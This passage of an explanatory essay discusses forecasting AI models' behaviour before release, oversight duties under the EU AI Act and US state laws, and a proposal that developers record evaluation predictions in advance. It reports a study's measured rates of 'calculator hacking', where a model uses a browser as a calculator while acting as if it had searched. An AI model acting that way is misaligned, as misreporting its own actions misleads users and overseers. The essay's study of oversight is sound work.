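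The fuller account by Williams and colleagues is less favourable. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real-world data used to check them, but those forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which may be fixable.

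They also compared the forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and was no better overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half. Forecasts are most useful for these large changes, but nobody could be sure beforehand which rates would change that much.

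OpenAI's safety report for a new model, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), also includes such estimates. It estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies might violate the company's harassment policy before other safeguards take effect, and warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another simulation, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

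These forecasts are useful, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI understands the models, because they come from running the new model on realistic conversations. Turner's test forbids running the model, and Chan's proposal lets developers use earlier results but not run the test evaluations beforehand.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check OpenAI's forecasts, because its users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of older conversations with ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. A regulator could therefore make rough forecasts without the company's records, but would still need them to check whether the forecasts were right.

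Developers also forecast a new model's average test scores by extrapolating from smaller models, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists work by OpenAI in 2023 as an example. They can do this without knowing how the new model will behave in a particular case. No developer seems to have published how accurately its staff could predict a finished model's detailed evaluation results without running the evaluations.

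### What the law requires

The closest legal requirement is the rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*). Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it. The Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the rule covers systems like the bank's loan model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, but a delay wouldn't change what overseers need to understand.

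Article 14 doesn't mention a prediction test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether a company has met the article's oversight requirement. It notes that overseers must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A prediction test could give some evidence of whether an overseer knows a model's limitations, particularly if she had to predict where the model will be wrong, but it couldn't show that she would resist a wrong recommendation on a busy day.

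Other rules apply to the developers of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it commit to assessing and reducing the most serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. As of December 2026, none of these appears to require developers to predict the results of an evaluation before running it, or to reach any particular score.

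### Recording predictions before requiring a score

It would be too early to make release depend on a minimum score. Few experts have published forecasts of what a particular model will do, so regulators have no good way to tell what score a competent developer should reach. They could block well-understood models by setting the standard too high, but if they set it too low, developers could cite a pass as proof of safety, as Hubinger feared would happen with behavioural tests.

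Requiring developers to record their predictions is easier to justify. Before running a major evaluation, a developer could give an outside body its probability for each result, then publish the predictions with the results. The developer already has to design and run the evaluation, so this would add little work. Chan suggests that developers start with internal trials, varying how much time, information and computing power the predictors get.

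Some of the groundwork for such a requirement exists. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, and two of them work at the European Commission's AI Office. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) announced a public contest to predict how models respond to hidden test questions after seeing only a few of their other responses. Contestants submitted code, so the contest doesn't test a developer's staff, but it offers an example of how to keep test questions secret.

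A few years of recorded predictions would show whether some developers predict their models much better than others, which Chan regards as an open question. If some do, a regulator would have a basis for setting a standard. Banks can ask a supplier now, without waiting for a law, what results it expected from its last round of evaluations, when it wrote those predictions down, and which of them were wrong.
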